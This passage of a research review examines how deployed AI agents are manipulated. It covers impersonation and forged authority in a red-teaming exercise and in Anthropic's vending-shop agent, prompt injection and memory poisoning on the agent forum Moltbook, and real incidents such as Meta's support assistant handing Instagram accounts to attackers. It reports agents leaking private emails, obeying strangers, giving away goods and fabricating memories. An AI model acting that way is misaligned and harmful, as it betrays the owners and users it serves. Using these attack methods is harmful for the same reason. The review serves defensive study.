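Doug and Mira checked the story poorly, though. They asked Andy's Discord account whether it was really him and treated the answer as proof, but a thief who had stolen the account would have given the same answer. They also took reassurance from each other's conclusions, although both relied on the same account. When the researcher offered other evidence, such as a photograph, Doug replied that accepting it would let him define what counted as proof. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves an owner who has really lost their account with no way to regain the agent's trust. If the story had been true, Doug and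 Mira would probably have gone on obeying the thief, so a fair test would include such a case.

### Crude overrides and plausible rules

Ash refused fake system instructions, but it obeyed a constitution that an outsider controlled and a stranger who used its owner's name. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5 throughout, so a difference between models cannot explain the contrast. Shapira and colleagues suggest that low-effort social attacks may be a more immediate threat to deployed agents than the technical jailbreaks that dominate the literature.

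However, Ash may have been reacting to what the attackers requested rather than how they presented it, since the attacks differed in both. The fake system messages were requests for help with spreading hostile instructions or starting a car without its key, and a model might refuse such requests from anyone, whereas removing banned members is normal work for an agent that manages a server.

Two other cases fit this explanation. A researcher flattered Ash to get it to forge the sender of an email and assured it that the exercise would harm nobody, but Ash refused every time. Another told Jarvis that a bank account number was wrong and urged it to edit the stored emails directly, arguing that its designers must have given it access to the storage for this purpose. Jarvis also refused. Both researchers used social pressure and a plausible story, but what they asked for still looked wrong.

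Harmful requests, however, often succeeded when they resembled routine administration. Jarvis refused a direct request for a social security number, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email containing it. A researcher blamed Ash for a lost email, claimed to be short of time, and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash gave him details of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, and then the contents of nine.

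Apparent authority probably influenced Ash's compliance, in addition to the content of the requests. Ash tried to manipulate another agent into shutting down when the constitution called for it, although this is not routine administration. It also sent out a serious accusation when its supposed owner claimed there was an emergency. To separate the two influences, researchers could present one harmless and one harmful request in three forms each: a plain message, a fake system message, and a rule in a constitution that the agent had helped to write.

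The cases also don't establish that Claude was safer than Kimi. Shapira and colleagues describe no attempt to use the constitution or the private-channel impersonation on Doug or Mira. The deception these two agents resisted was also easier to spot, because it came from the researcher's own email address. They did badly in other tests. Both carried out most requests from non-owners to run commands and move files. When a researcher asked them to remember all their conversations, each started a memory file about her that grew with every exchange. She then sent a series of emails with large attachments. The mail server stopped working after the tenth, and neither agent warned the owner.

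Even agents running on the same model behaved differently. When a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later saw Mira's summary of the day and warned that the requests looked like social engineering. Mira asked their owner for guidance and told Doug that it would stop complying with such requests. This exchange made the agents more cautious, but a bad rule could also spread through messages between agents, which is how Ash's constitution reached Jarvis.

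### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

The study's website counts ten of the 16 cases as vulnerabilities and six as safety behaviours. These counts are not a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that serious vulnerabilities exist, for which one success is enough, and they explicitly did not try to estimate rates. They selected cases that illustrated distinct problems and did not document every failed attempt. For example, they report the impersonation of Chris as one success and do not count the failures that came before it.

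Sixteen cases also cannot represent the messages a public agent receives. The participants were AI researchers whom the organisers had encouraged to cause trouble, and the agents had unusually broad permissions. Both conditions would tend to make failures more common or more damaging than on the radio server. But the exercise lasted only two weeks, whereas a moderator's opponents could keep trying for years and share what they learn.

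Shapira and colleagues also describe their results in conflicting ways. In the paper, they group most of the successful refusals under failed attempts, meaning that the researchers failed to demonstrate the risk they had in mind. On the study's website, they object that this wording inverts the finding, because the agents behaved correctly. The disagreement matters to a reader who counts cases. A failed attack is evidence of safety only to the extent that the attack was a good one, and an exploratory exercise has no standard for judging that.

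The researchers published the chat and session logs, so others can check what happened. The logs have already helped correct the paper. The original reported that Ash and Flux exchanged messages in a loop for at least nine days. The revised edition by Shapira and colleagues reports that the loop lasted about an hour before the agents stopped their own scheduled tasks. Bau Lab's *Suggestions* collects further proposed corrections based on comparing the paper with the logs. Both editions give essentially the same account of the impersonation and the dispute over the names.

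### An agent that ran a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that an agent ran in the company's San Francisco office in 2025, with help from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. It also kept notes about the business because the shop's full history would not fit in its context.

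The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But customers talked it into many discounts, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

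This resembles the contrast in Ash's behaviour, but in a different model with different software. It has the same ambiguity, because a shopkeeper is allowed to give discounts but nobody is allowed to explain how to make a dangerous substance. Anthropic speculates that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to grant customers' requests. Shapira and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Ash's concessions in the dispute over the names. Neither group tested the explanation by changing the training.

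Claudius also created a false record without any attacker. For part of 1 April 2025, it claimed to be a person who would deliver products in a blue blazer. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security team told it that someone had modified it to believe this as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated the explanation to employees and went back to normal. A false entry in an agent's memory therefore does not prove that somebody planted it.

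In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and received better tools and instructions. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise it, but no new defences against jailbreaks. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items, partly because employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. However, Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect of two agents running on the same model.

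While staff were choosing a name for the shop's supervising agent, one employee falsely claimed that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", the suggestion of a colleague named Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius confused naming the agent with electing a leader and announced that Mihir was now the shop's chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control. As with Ash's constitution, a seemingly legitimate procedure changed who the agent treated as having authority, although Claudius's own confusion contributed.

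### The shop in a newsroom

Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the shop in a three-week run that began in mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern, who hosted it, described the results in an account that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

The version on Sonnet 3.7 reportedly kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then made everything free, supposedly for one day. The newspaper's director of data journalism later cited a fake company rule about disclosing people's identities, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius set all its prices to zero. By then it had also approved buying a games console and a live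 fish, and the shop was more than $1,000 in debt.

The fake company rule may have worked faster than the role-play because it came after the Soviet story, which had already led Claudius to give goods away and may have made it more likely to agree. The journalists all used the same agent, and nobody reset it between their attempts as a laboratory would have done. An agent moderating a public community would have the same problem, because one member's attack could make the next member's easier.

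After a week, Anthropic switched the shop to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash. For a while, Claudius turned down requests for lower prices and special purchases. The reporter who had told the Soviet story then claimed, in a PDF she produced, that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also forged minutes of a board meeting in which the board suspended Seymour's approval powers and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour, and the two agents discussed it. Seymour accepted the decision, and everything became free again.

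The documents claimed that a higher authority had changed Claudius's instructions to make a profit, rather than telling Claudius to ignore them. Seymour was meant to stop bad decisions, but it was another model reading the same claims, and its instructions apparently gave it no reliable way to find out who sat on the board. The radio server's owner would have the same problem if she added a second agent to approve removals and a member forged an announcement from her.

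Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius might have lost track of its goals because its context had filled up with instructions and conversations. That could have contributed, but convincing forged minutes might also mislead an agent that had just started work. Showing the same documents to a fresh copy of the agent would help test this, but neither Stern nor Anthropic reports doing so. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, said the version in the shop had fewer guardrails than the Claude models available to customers, so the forged documents might work less well on those models. Anthropic confirms that the newsroom run was an adversarial test but refers readers to the newspaper for what happened, so the details come from Stern's account alone.

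## Measurements of public feeds that agents read and write

On a public feed, an attacker can write one post and wait for agents to read it, rather than choosing an agent and interacting with it directly, as people did in the live exercises. The largest such feed is Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that Matt Schlicht opened to AI agents on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there in topic communities called submolts, and the site invites humans only to watch. Researchers have collected millions of its posts and comments, which are good evidence of what agents write but much weaker evidence of what they do after reading.

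### A standing channel of instruction

Every agent that joins Moltbook regularly fetches instructions from the site's server and follows them, so the site's operators can keep directing it. They have used these instructions to make agents return more often. The interval was originally a few hours, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found from archived copies that the operators cut it to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that had checked every four hours would then check eight times as often, even if its owner had changed nothing.

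Around 1 March, a new version of the text file added an instruction for agents not to post just because some time had passed. Average daily posts fell from about 33,900 to 17,600, a large change for such an edit, although the researchers had only four days of data after it. An edit in mid-February forbade cryptocurrency promotion in the main community. The number of such posts there fell by 83%, but this overstates the edit's effect because other posts became rarer too. The share of posts about cryptocurrency fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

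The channel is also only as safe as the server behind it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected within days of the launch, and that the news site 404 Media found that outsiders could post as any agent. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login. These flaws concerned accounts and posts, but they give little reason to assume the instruction file was better protected.

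### Posts that could prompt action

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, measured how often agents post instructions for one another. They analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents, using a list of words that often appear in instructions. The list included verbs such as "run" and "execute", words of obligation such as "should" and "must", and phrases such as "how to". Each post received a score:

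score = (number of listed words) / (total number of words)

Any post with a score above zero counted as "action-inducing". There were 7,173 of these, or 18.4%.

Since one listed word is enough, the count would include an order to send passwords to a stranger, but also advice that agents should back up their notes. It could also include warnings about attacks. When the site launched, The Decoder's *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone where AI agents discuss cybersecurity* reported that its most popular post warned agents about installing skills they had not read. The count would also miss a false claim about a supplier if it contained none of the listed words. The true share of attacks could therefore be higher or lower than 18.4%. That figure is also surprisingly low for words as common as "do" and "use", which suggests that the matching was narrower than described.

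Manik and Wang also sorted the comments by keyword. Most were neutral or fitted no category, endorsements outnumbered warnings, and hostile replies were rare. Posts with instruction words drew a larger share of warnings and a slightly smaller share of endorsements, though they report no percentages or statistical test for this. They see the difference as a sign that agents police risky advice, but it may arise because posts about danger attract comments about danger. If one agent posts that others should beware of unread skills, and another replies that such skills are unsafe, the reply counts as a warning against the post even though it agrees with it.

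The comments also don't show whether any agent carried out an instruction, and Manik and Wang could not see the agents' tool calls. An agent can praise an instruction and ignore it, or follow it without commenting, and there was only about one comment for every seven posts.

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower search, using patterns for specific attacks, on about 483,000 posts and comments from the site's first nine days. Of the 15,915 instances they found, about 590 (3.7%) were prompt injection, which is 0.12% of everything they searched. Li cites a study by Simula Research Laboratory that found injections in 2.6% of content, about 20 times that rate. In a separate scan for security problems, Zhang, Mei and colleagues found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, such as telling them to ignore their instructions. These large differences mostly reflect the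 choice of patterns.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues conclude that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection because it was more common and its posts had the highest scores, but neither finding shows that agents complied. Attack posts scored 309 on average, against 51 for normal posts. However, four posts scored between about 586,000 and 731,000 each, and if the average includes them, they account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. The votes may also be unreliable, because one popular post contained working code that exploited a bug in the voting system.

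Of the replies to attack posts, 7.5% were defensive, 4.9% were compliant, and 17.0% treated the attack as a philosophical topic. Here too, "compliant" describes only what an agent wrote. One post contained a hidden instruction to reply with a certain word. Counting the replies that used the word would measure compliance directly, at least for harmless requests.

### How much of the feed is human

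If people wrote or ordered many of the posts, the feed is poor evidence of how agents behave on their own. Li estimated the human share from timing, on the theory that an agent woken by a heartbeat posts at regular intervals and that a person's prompts break the rhythm. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, he computed the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts:

CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (mean gap)

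Accounts below 0.5 counted as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by humans. The result was 15.3% autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% unclear.

These thresholds probably classify too few agents as autonomous, because an agent may not post every time its heartbeat wakes it. If it posts with probability *p* at each wake-up, independently of the others, the coefficient is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts at one in five would have a coefficient of 0.89 and count as unclear, even if no person ever prompted it.

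Outages matter even more. If an agent posted exactly every four hours except for one 44-hour gap while the site was down, its coefficient of variation over 20 gaps would be about 1.45, well into the human range. Unless Li excluded the shutdown, it could have moved many regular agents into the wrong group. The change in the heartbeat interval on 5 February could have done the same.

Li used the same shutdown to check the method. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, far above the overall share. Somebody had to log each agent in again, which suggests that these agents had attentive owners, though those owners did not necessarily choose what the agents posted.

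His evidence on the most famous posts is more persuasive. He traced six viral phenomena, including claims of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. Four showed signs of human involvement, one came from the site's own suggestions, and one was mixed. Zhang, Mei and colleagues also found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, as it would if many owners were prompting their agents.

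The number of people behind the accounts is disputed. According to Li, Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Four agent accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li collected. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked accounts on the social network X, nearly all with a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. However, 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and one person can open many such accounts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents.

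This matters to an agent that reads the feed because twenty accounts that agree may belong to one person.

### Whether agents influence one another

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents on Moltbook change what they write in response to others. They converted each post into a vector that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects have similar vectors. For every comment, they compared the commenter's posts before and after with the post it had commented on:

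Δ = (average similarity of the next 20 posts) − (average similarity of the previous 20 posts)

Commenting on a post had no visible effect on whether agents moved towards its subject. Δ would tend to be positive if it did, but it centred on zero, much as it did for randomly chosen posts that the agent had not commented on. Votes had no visible effect either. The researchers took agents' posts in groups of ten and checked whether the next group moved towards the posts that had scored best. It moved towards them no more than when the researchers shuffled the scores.

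Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, found more social influence in data on 148,000 agents. Agents tended to write more posts after their most upvoted one than before it, especially if they were popular. They also complained about unwanted content, in 305 of the 886 posts that discussed token-minting spam in communities devoted to other subjects. These findings are compatible with those of Li, Li and Zhou, since votes might change how much an agent posts without changing its subjects. The effect of votes is uncertain, because if high scores were easier to get in the site's first busy days, most agents would have more posts after their most upvoted one even if votes had no effect.

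Memory poisoning can succeed without changing what an agent usually talks about, so low social influence doesn't show that agents are safe from it. If the radio server's moderator read on Moltbook that a certain shop was reliable and stored the claim, the average meaning of its next 20 posts would hardly change. The harm would come when a member asked it where to buy valves and it recommended that shop.

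### From background browsing to the owner's answers

In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this route, in which content passes from a feed into an agent's memory and then into its answers. In the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, heartbeats ran in the background in the same session as the owner's chat. Content the agent read during a heartbeat could therefore still be in its context when the owner next wrote. If the agent decided that nothing needed attention, the chat window showed nothing from that heartbeat.

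The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook to plant false posts without exposing real agents to them. The posts recommended software versions with known security holes, promoted the riskier of two invented financial services, or discussed academic papers that did not exist. None of the posts contained commands. Five agents with different personas, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read them. The same model then judged whether the agents' later answers relied on the false information, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

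In the first study, the agents had to answer in the same session, right after the heartbeat. Agreement in the comments misled them more than a moderator's name on the post did. With both present, the agent with a "bold" persona was misled in 61.1% of cases and the "skeptical" one in 16.7%. Letting the agents search the web during the task did not reliably help, since an agent could skip the search or still trust the forum. The effect of agreement is a concern for feeds where one person can run many accounts, because that person can fake it.

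In the second study, the researchers added ordinary conversation and then a request to save memories, worded with varying strength. They started a new session before asking the question, so only stored memories could carry the false claim over. The third study used the same procedure, except that instead of going straight to the false post, the agent browsed a community in which one post in 20 was false. The table shows the results without web search.

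| Owner's request | Saved, false post only | Misled later, false post only | Saved, one false post in 20 | Misled later, one false post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint to note anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request to save what it learned | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
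| Request to review the whole session and save useful findings to MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The first row is a control. Agents that read the false post but saved nothing never gave the wrong answer in a new session, so the later errors almost certainly came from memory and were not mistakes the model would have made anyway.

The paper's headline figures, 91% for saving and 76% for misleading later answers, come from the bottom row, where the owner explicitly asked the agent to go back over everything. Most owners would say something closer to the casual hint or the polite request, which led to wrong answers in 4.4% and 11.1% of cases on a mixed feed. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per row, so the small drop from the polite request to the direct instruction on the mixed feed could easily be chance.

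Web search helped more once the forum thread had left the context. With the strongest request, it reduced wrong answers from 75.6% to 42.2% when the agent had seen only the false post, and from 17.8% to 11.1% on the mixed feed. Most of the first reduction came from the invented financial services, perhaps because a service looks suspicious when a search finds no trace of it.

The owner of the radio server might let her moderator browse Moltbook for restoration news. One evening she thanks it and asks it to save anything important. She means their decisions about the swap meet, but the session also contains a thread in which several accounts praise the same shop. The moderator saves both, and its notes may not record that she never saw the thread.

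The experiment covers one model and one early version of OpenClaw. In February, after the tests, a contributor proposed removing uneventful heartbeats from the session record. This would close part of the route, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that the risk remains as long as background reading and the owner's chat share a context. They did not measure how much the change reduces the risk.

### From one agent to the next

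An attack that spreads by itself has to do more than mislead the agents that read it. Each compromised agent must pass it on, and on average each must compromise more than one other. Let *c* be the number of other agents that read what a compromised agent writes, and *q* the chance that a reader both takes up the text and passes it on. The average number of new cases per case is

R = c × q

If R is 0.8, an attack that starts with one compromised agent reaches about five in total, counting the first, and then dies out. If R is 1.5, the tenth round alone would compromise about 58 more agents, provided enough uncompromised agents remained.

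The email worm Morris II showed in March 2024 that such copying is possible. That same year, Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and kept images in memory. One doctored image in one agent's memory was enough to compromise almost all the agents. But every agent ran on the same model, LLaVA-1.5, and kept meeting new partners, whereas a real feed has a mixture of models and many of its posts get little attention.

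Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have mostly measured single steps of this process. In the shared-memory attack by Dong and colleagues, one user's records misled an agent when it worked for another user. Yang and colleagues found copies multiplying inside one agent's memory. In the live exercise, Ash sent another agent the link to its altered constitution. All three results make spread more plausible, but none measured R, which would require tracking how many other agents each newly compromised agent went on to compromise.

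The heartbeat experiment also covers only one step, but it allows a rough estimate of R. On the mixed feed, at most 17.8% of agents later gave a misled answer. If every misled agent also posted the claim, each post would need about six readers for R to exceed one. If only one in ten posted it, each post would need about 57. Nobody measured how often misled agents repost, and the rates of misled answers depend on the owner asking the agent to save its findings.

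Moltbook's public records contain posts, comments and votes, but they do not show which agents read a post or what those agents stored. Feng and colleagues found that 65.6% of posts received no comments, though agents may have read them without replying. Li found that the characteristic content of a thread faded quickly as agents replied to one another. In threads started by human-influenced accounts, it halved every 0.58 levels of reply. If the decay were steady, about 30% would remain after one reply in those threads and about 38% in autonomous threads. Ordinary conversation therefore seems to carry injected content poorly, though text designed to make agents copy it word for word might last longer.

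On 9 February, agents on Moltbook published 356,389 posts in a fixed format for minting tokens, 96% of all posts that day. Such a surge could come from agents compromising one another, but owners who want tokens can also produce it by running the same script on many agents. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found one operation that posted an identical minting message 2,411 times under 136 names. To show that an instruction had spread between agents, researchers would need to find the same unusual instruction in agents with different owners, and would need harness logs showing that each agent had read it before repeating it. None of these Moltbook studies has such logs, so they do not establish a self-sustaining attack, and they could have missed a small one.

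### Moltbook since the first weeks

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?*, an analysis published by the Brazilian magazine Exame on 2 October 2026, describes a site that had become more technical, with posting much more concentrated in a few accounts. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in a sample from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten most active accounts in the viral phase. The share of posts that mentioned Crustafarianism fell from 16.7% to 0.7%, while the share about security and permissions rose from 6.8% to 13.8%. The most popular titles in September included some about approvals that should expire.

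The site now reports 2.92 million registered agents, of which 7.3% are verified and linked to a human. It can require a reverse captcha, a test meant to show that the poster is a machine, but a machine that passes may still be acting under human supervision. The site's documentation still recommends that agents return every 30 minutes to read the feed, vote and reply. An agent that does this will mostly read what a few very active accounts have written, and it cannot easily tell who runs them.

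## Reports from deployed products

Reports of attacks on other deployed products, from ChatGPT to Instagram's customer support, give more detail than those on Moltbook about what the agents did and who was harmed. Some describe demonstrations, in which researchers attack a product through their own accounts to prove that an attack is possible. Others describe commercial manipulation, in which a business plants text to make AI assistants recommend it. The rest describe criminal use, in which attackers steal or damage something.

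Demonstrations are easy to mistake for real incidents. Two of the three "real-world incidents" of memory poisoning that Dash and colleagues cite, in Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, were researchers' demonstrations. The third, in Microsoft Azure, appears to refer to a report on marketing. None of the three involved a known theft.

In the best-known early case, in September 2022, Twitter users pranked a GPT-3 bot that the jobs site Remoteli.io ran to reply to posts about remote work. Ars Technica reported that the bot would follow new instructions users put in their posts. It was meant to write cheerful remarks about working from home, but users got it to accept blame for the 1986 Challenger disaster and make mock threats. Its operators took it offline. The only known damage was embarrassment, but because the bot replied in public, anyone could see which wording had worked and copy it. Members of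 a chat server could likewise copy wording that worked on an AI moderator in an open channel.

### Researchers' demonstrations

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to save false memories about him, including that he was 102 years old, by having it read content that contained instructions to remember them. OpenAI treated his report as a safety matter, not a security flaw. That September he showed a more serious attack in the ChatGPT app for Macs. He planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to send everything he typed, and its own replies, to a server he controlled. Because it was stored there, the instruction applied in every new conversation.

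The attack violated users' expectations that they decide what ChatGPT remembers about them and that their conversations stay private. Rehberger tested it only on himself. OpenAI then blocked the route by which the data left the app, but a malicious web page could still get ChatGPT to save memories the user hadn't asked for.

In February 2025 Rehberger planted false memories in Google's Gemini using a document with an instruction that took effect when the user next gave an ordinary reply. Google rated the risk as low because an attacker would first have to trick someone into opening the document, and because Gemini's memory had a limited effect on a conversation. That assessment is reasonable for a private assistant, but the first reason doesn't apply to an agent working as a moderator, which opens strangers' documents as a routine part of its job.

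The demonstration closest to the radio server involved ElizaOS, an open-source harness whose agents can hold and spend cryptocurrency. One ElizaOS agent may serve many people on several platforms and keep a single memory for all of them. In 2025, Atharv Singh Patlan and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, sent such an agent a Discord message that imitated a record of earlier instructions about where to send payments, and the agent saved it. When a different user later asked for a transfer on another platform, the agent sent the money to the researchers' address instead of the recipient the user had chosen.

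The researchers used their own accounts, so nobody lost money. ElizaOS's creator, Shaw Walters, responded that administrators should limit what an agent can do, much as a website's owner decides which buttons visitors can press. This would help an agent that doesn't need to send money, but not one whose job is to send it, because the harmful payment used the same tool as a legitimate one.

Later that year Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock, a service for making agents. A user gave the assistant a link to a hostile web page. Text on the page imitated part of the prompt that Bedrock uses to summarise a finished session, and the summary carried the attacker's instruction into memory. In a later session, the assistant helped the user with a booking and sent the details to an outside server without telling the user.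 Again, there were no real victims. Unit 42 did not consider this a flaw in Bedrock, and Amazon recommended protective settings that developers can switch on. Bedrock was a commercial product, but the travel assistant existed only for the test, so this case falls between a laboratory experiment and an attack on a deployed agent.

These demonstrations show that memory poisoning works in commercial software as well as in research prototypes, but not how often it works.

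### Commercial manipulation

Some businesses try to poison assistants' memories as marketing. Many web pages have a button for summarising the page with AI. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a request already typed in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also include instructions for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations.

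Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind ("over 50" in Microsoft's summary) in links that people had received by email. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, where biased advice could do serious harm. Website owners can add such buttons with free tools advertised as giving them a "presence in AI memory", which probably explains why so many unrelated companies had the same idea.

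An assistant's memory should reflect what its user wants. This method is unusual because the text arrives as the user's own message. Even a harness that carefully recorded where text came from would label it as coming from the user, who clicked the button but probably never read the request. Labels that distinguish the user's text from outside text would therefore not catch it.

Microsoft reports no confirmed harm from these prompts. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a business owner who loses the company's reserves by following bad cryptocurrency advice. It counted the prompts in links but not how often people clicked the links or assistants saved the prompts to memory, and it notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Some behaviour previously reported in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant, no longer occurred. Copilot now filters known injection patterns,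 tries to separate the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users inspect and delete what it has saved.

The manipulation could also help people other than the company that paid for it. Many of these sites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that trusts a site may also trust what strangers post there. If the radio server's moderator had saved a parts shop as an authoritative source, it might give too much weight to a false review on the shop's website.

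Some site owners put instructions for AI assistants in their own pages. In a March 2026 survey of injections on the web, Unit 42 describes a spa's site with hidden instructions to write only a positive review, and a personal site with instructions for hiring software to rate the site's owner as extremely qualified. Both injections target a single answer and don't depend on the agent having memory, although an agent that saved its conclusion would keep the bias.

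### Criminal use

The spread of altered software from Cline, an open-source coding assistant, began with a community-facing AI agent. In early 2026, Cline's developers used the agent to sort problem reports, which anyone can file on GitHub. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report's title could make the agent run commands. The automated job that ran the agent shared stored build files with the process that released new versions, so an attacker could get from the agent into the release process and obtain the credentials for publishing Cline.

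Khan published his findings on 9 February and said that Cline had not answered his private warnings. The developers then removed the agent, but at least one publishing credential still worked. On 17 February somebody used it to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours before the developers replaced it and cancelled the credential. The most likely explanation is that the attacker got the credential by the route Khan described.

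The attack made the agent obey a stranger's report that it was only supposed to sort. The confirmed damage was modest because the attacker installed OpenClaw, which is legitimate software, but they could have installed almost anything. The agent didn't need persistent memory for the attack to work, because stored build files let one tampered task affect a later, more powerful one.

The largest confirmed harm involved Meta's AI support assistant. In March 2026 Meta began offering the assistant to Facebook and Instagram users, and it could reset passwords and change account details without human involvement. Attackers asked it to link other people's Instagram accounts to their own email addresses. Information Age's *Hackers use Meta AI to hijack Instagram accounts* describes how the assistant sent a verification code to the new address and, once the attacker entered it, offered to reset the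 password. Entering the code proved only that the attacker controlled the new address, which didn't establish ownership of the account.

Hackers put pro-Iranian images on the dormant Obama White House Instagram account and the account of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Others took short usernames to resell. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that two of these names had a combined market value of over $1 million. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports, based on Meta's breach notification letter, that the abuse went on for months and affected thousands of people.

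Accounts of Meta's fix differ. According to The Decoder, Meta switched off the vulnerable functions on the evening of Friday 29 May, but Krebs on Security reports that instructions for the attack were spreading on Telegram on 31 May. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, a Meta spokesman said on Monday that the company had fixed the issue, and more users reported losing access to their accounts on Tuesday. Either the first fix was incomplete, or some owners were late to notice an earlier theft. The Decoder also says that the attack bypassed two-factor authentication, whereas Whittaker says it worked on accounts without it. Whittaker's version is more likely to be right because he wrote later and had seen Meta's letter.

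The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta's own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026) classifies the case as prompt injection. The assistant did follow an order from someone with no right to give it, but the attackers did not need a hidden instruction, a fake system message or an invented role. If Meta had told the assistant to confirm who owned an account, the attackers got it to break that rule. If not, the assistant correctly followed a bad procedure, and a web form without that check would have been just as easy to abuse.

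In either case, code could have prevented the theft, for example by requiring confirmation from the account's existing email address or a device Meta already recognized. Torres and colleagues cite the Meta case as evidence that attackers can easily manipulate agents with false information, then discuss what happens when such information enters long-term memory. The case is good evidence for the first point, but the attack did not depend on the assistant's memory.

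In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military" glasses. Its page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad despite the rule against fraudulent advertising, most of them invisible to human readers. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an ad reviewer in real use.

### Injections found on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other innocent uses, which left 9,676 pages with injections, or about eight in every million. These pages came from 285 hosts, roughly one in every 87,000.

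People who run websites wrote most of these injections. Only 1.8% came from comments and other user posts, the kind of text a moderator mostly reads. The researchers then added pages from two other search services and sorted all 15,387 injections by apparent purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
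| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

An injection can have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Many of these website owners were defending against AI systems that copy their pages, so a count of all injections would greatly overstate the number of attacks on users.

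Google searched several editions of the same archive and reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, search promotion, advice to AI summarisers and attempts to deter crawlers. The few attempts at theft were cruder than methods researchers had already published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a few pages or many.

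In Unit 42's data, 14.2% of injections aimed to destroy data, which the company rates as critical. It bases this rating on what the text asks for, not on whether it would work, because defenders can rarely see which injections succeed. One of the critical cases is a line on a website telling AI systems to delete their database. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more examples from live sites, with aims including fraud and stealing access keys. Both companies sell security products, which gives them a reason to emphasise the worst cases, though not to invent them.

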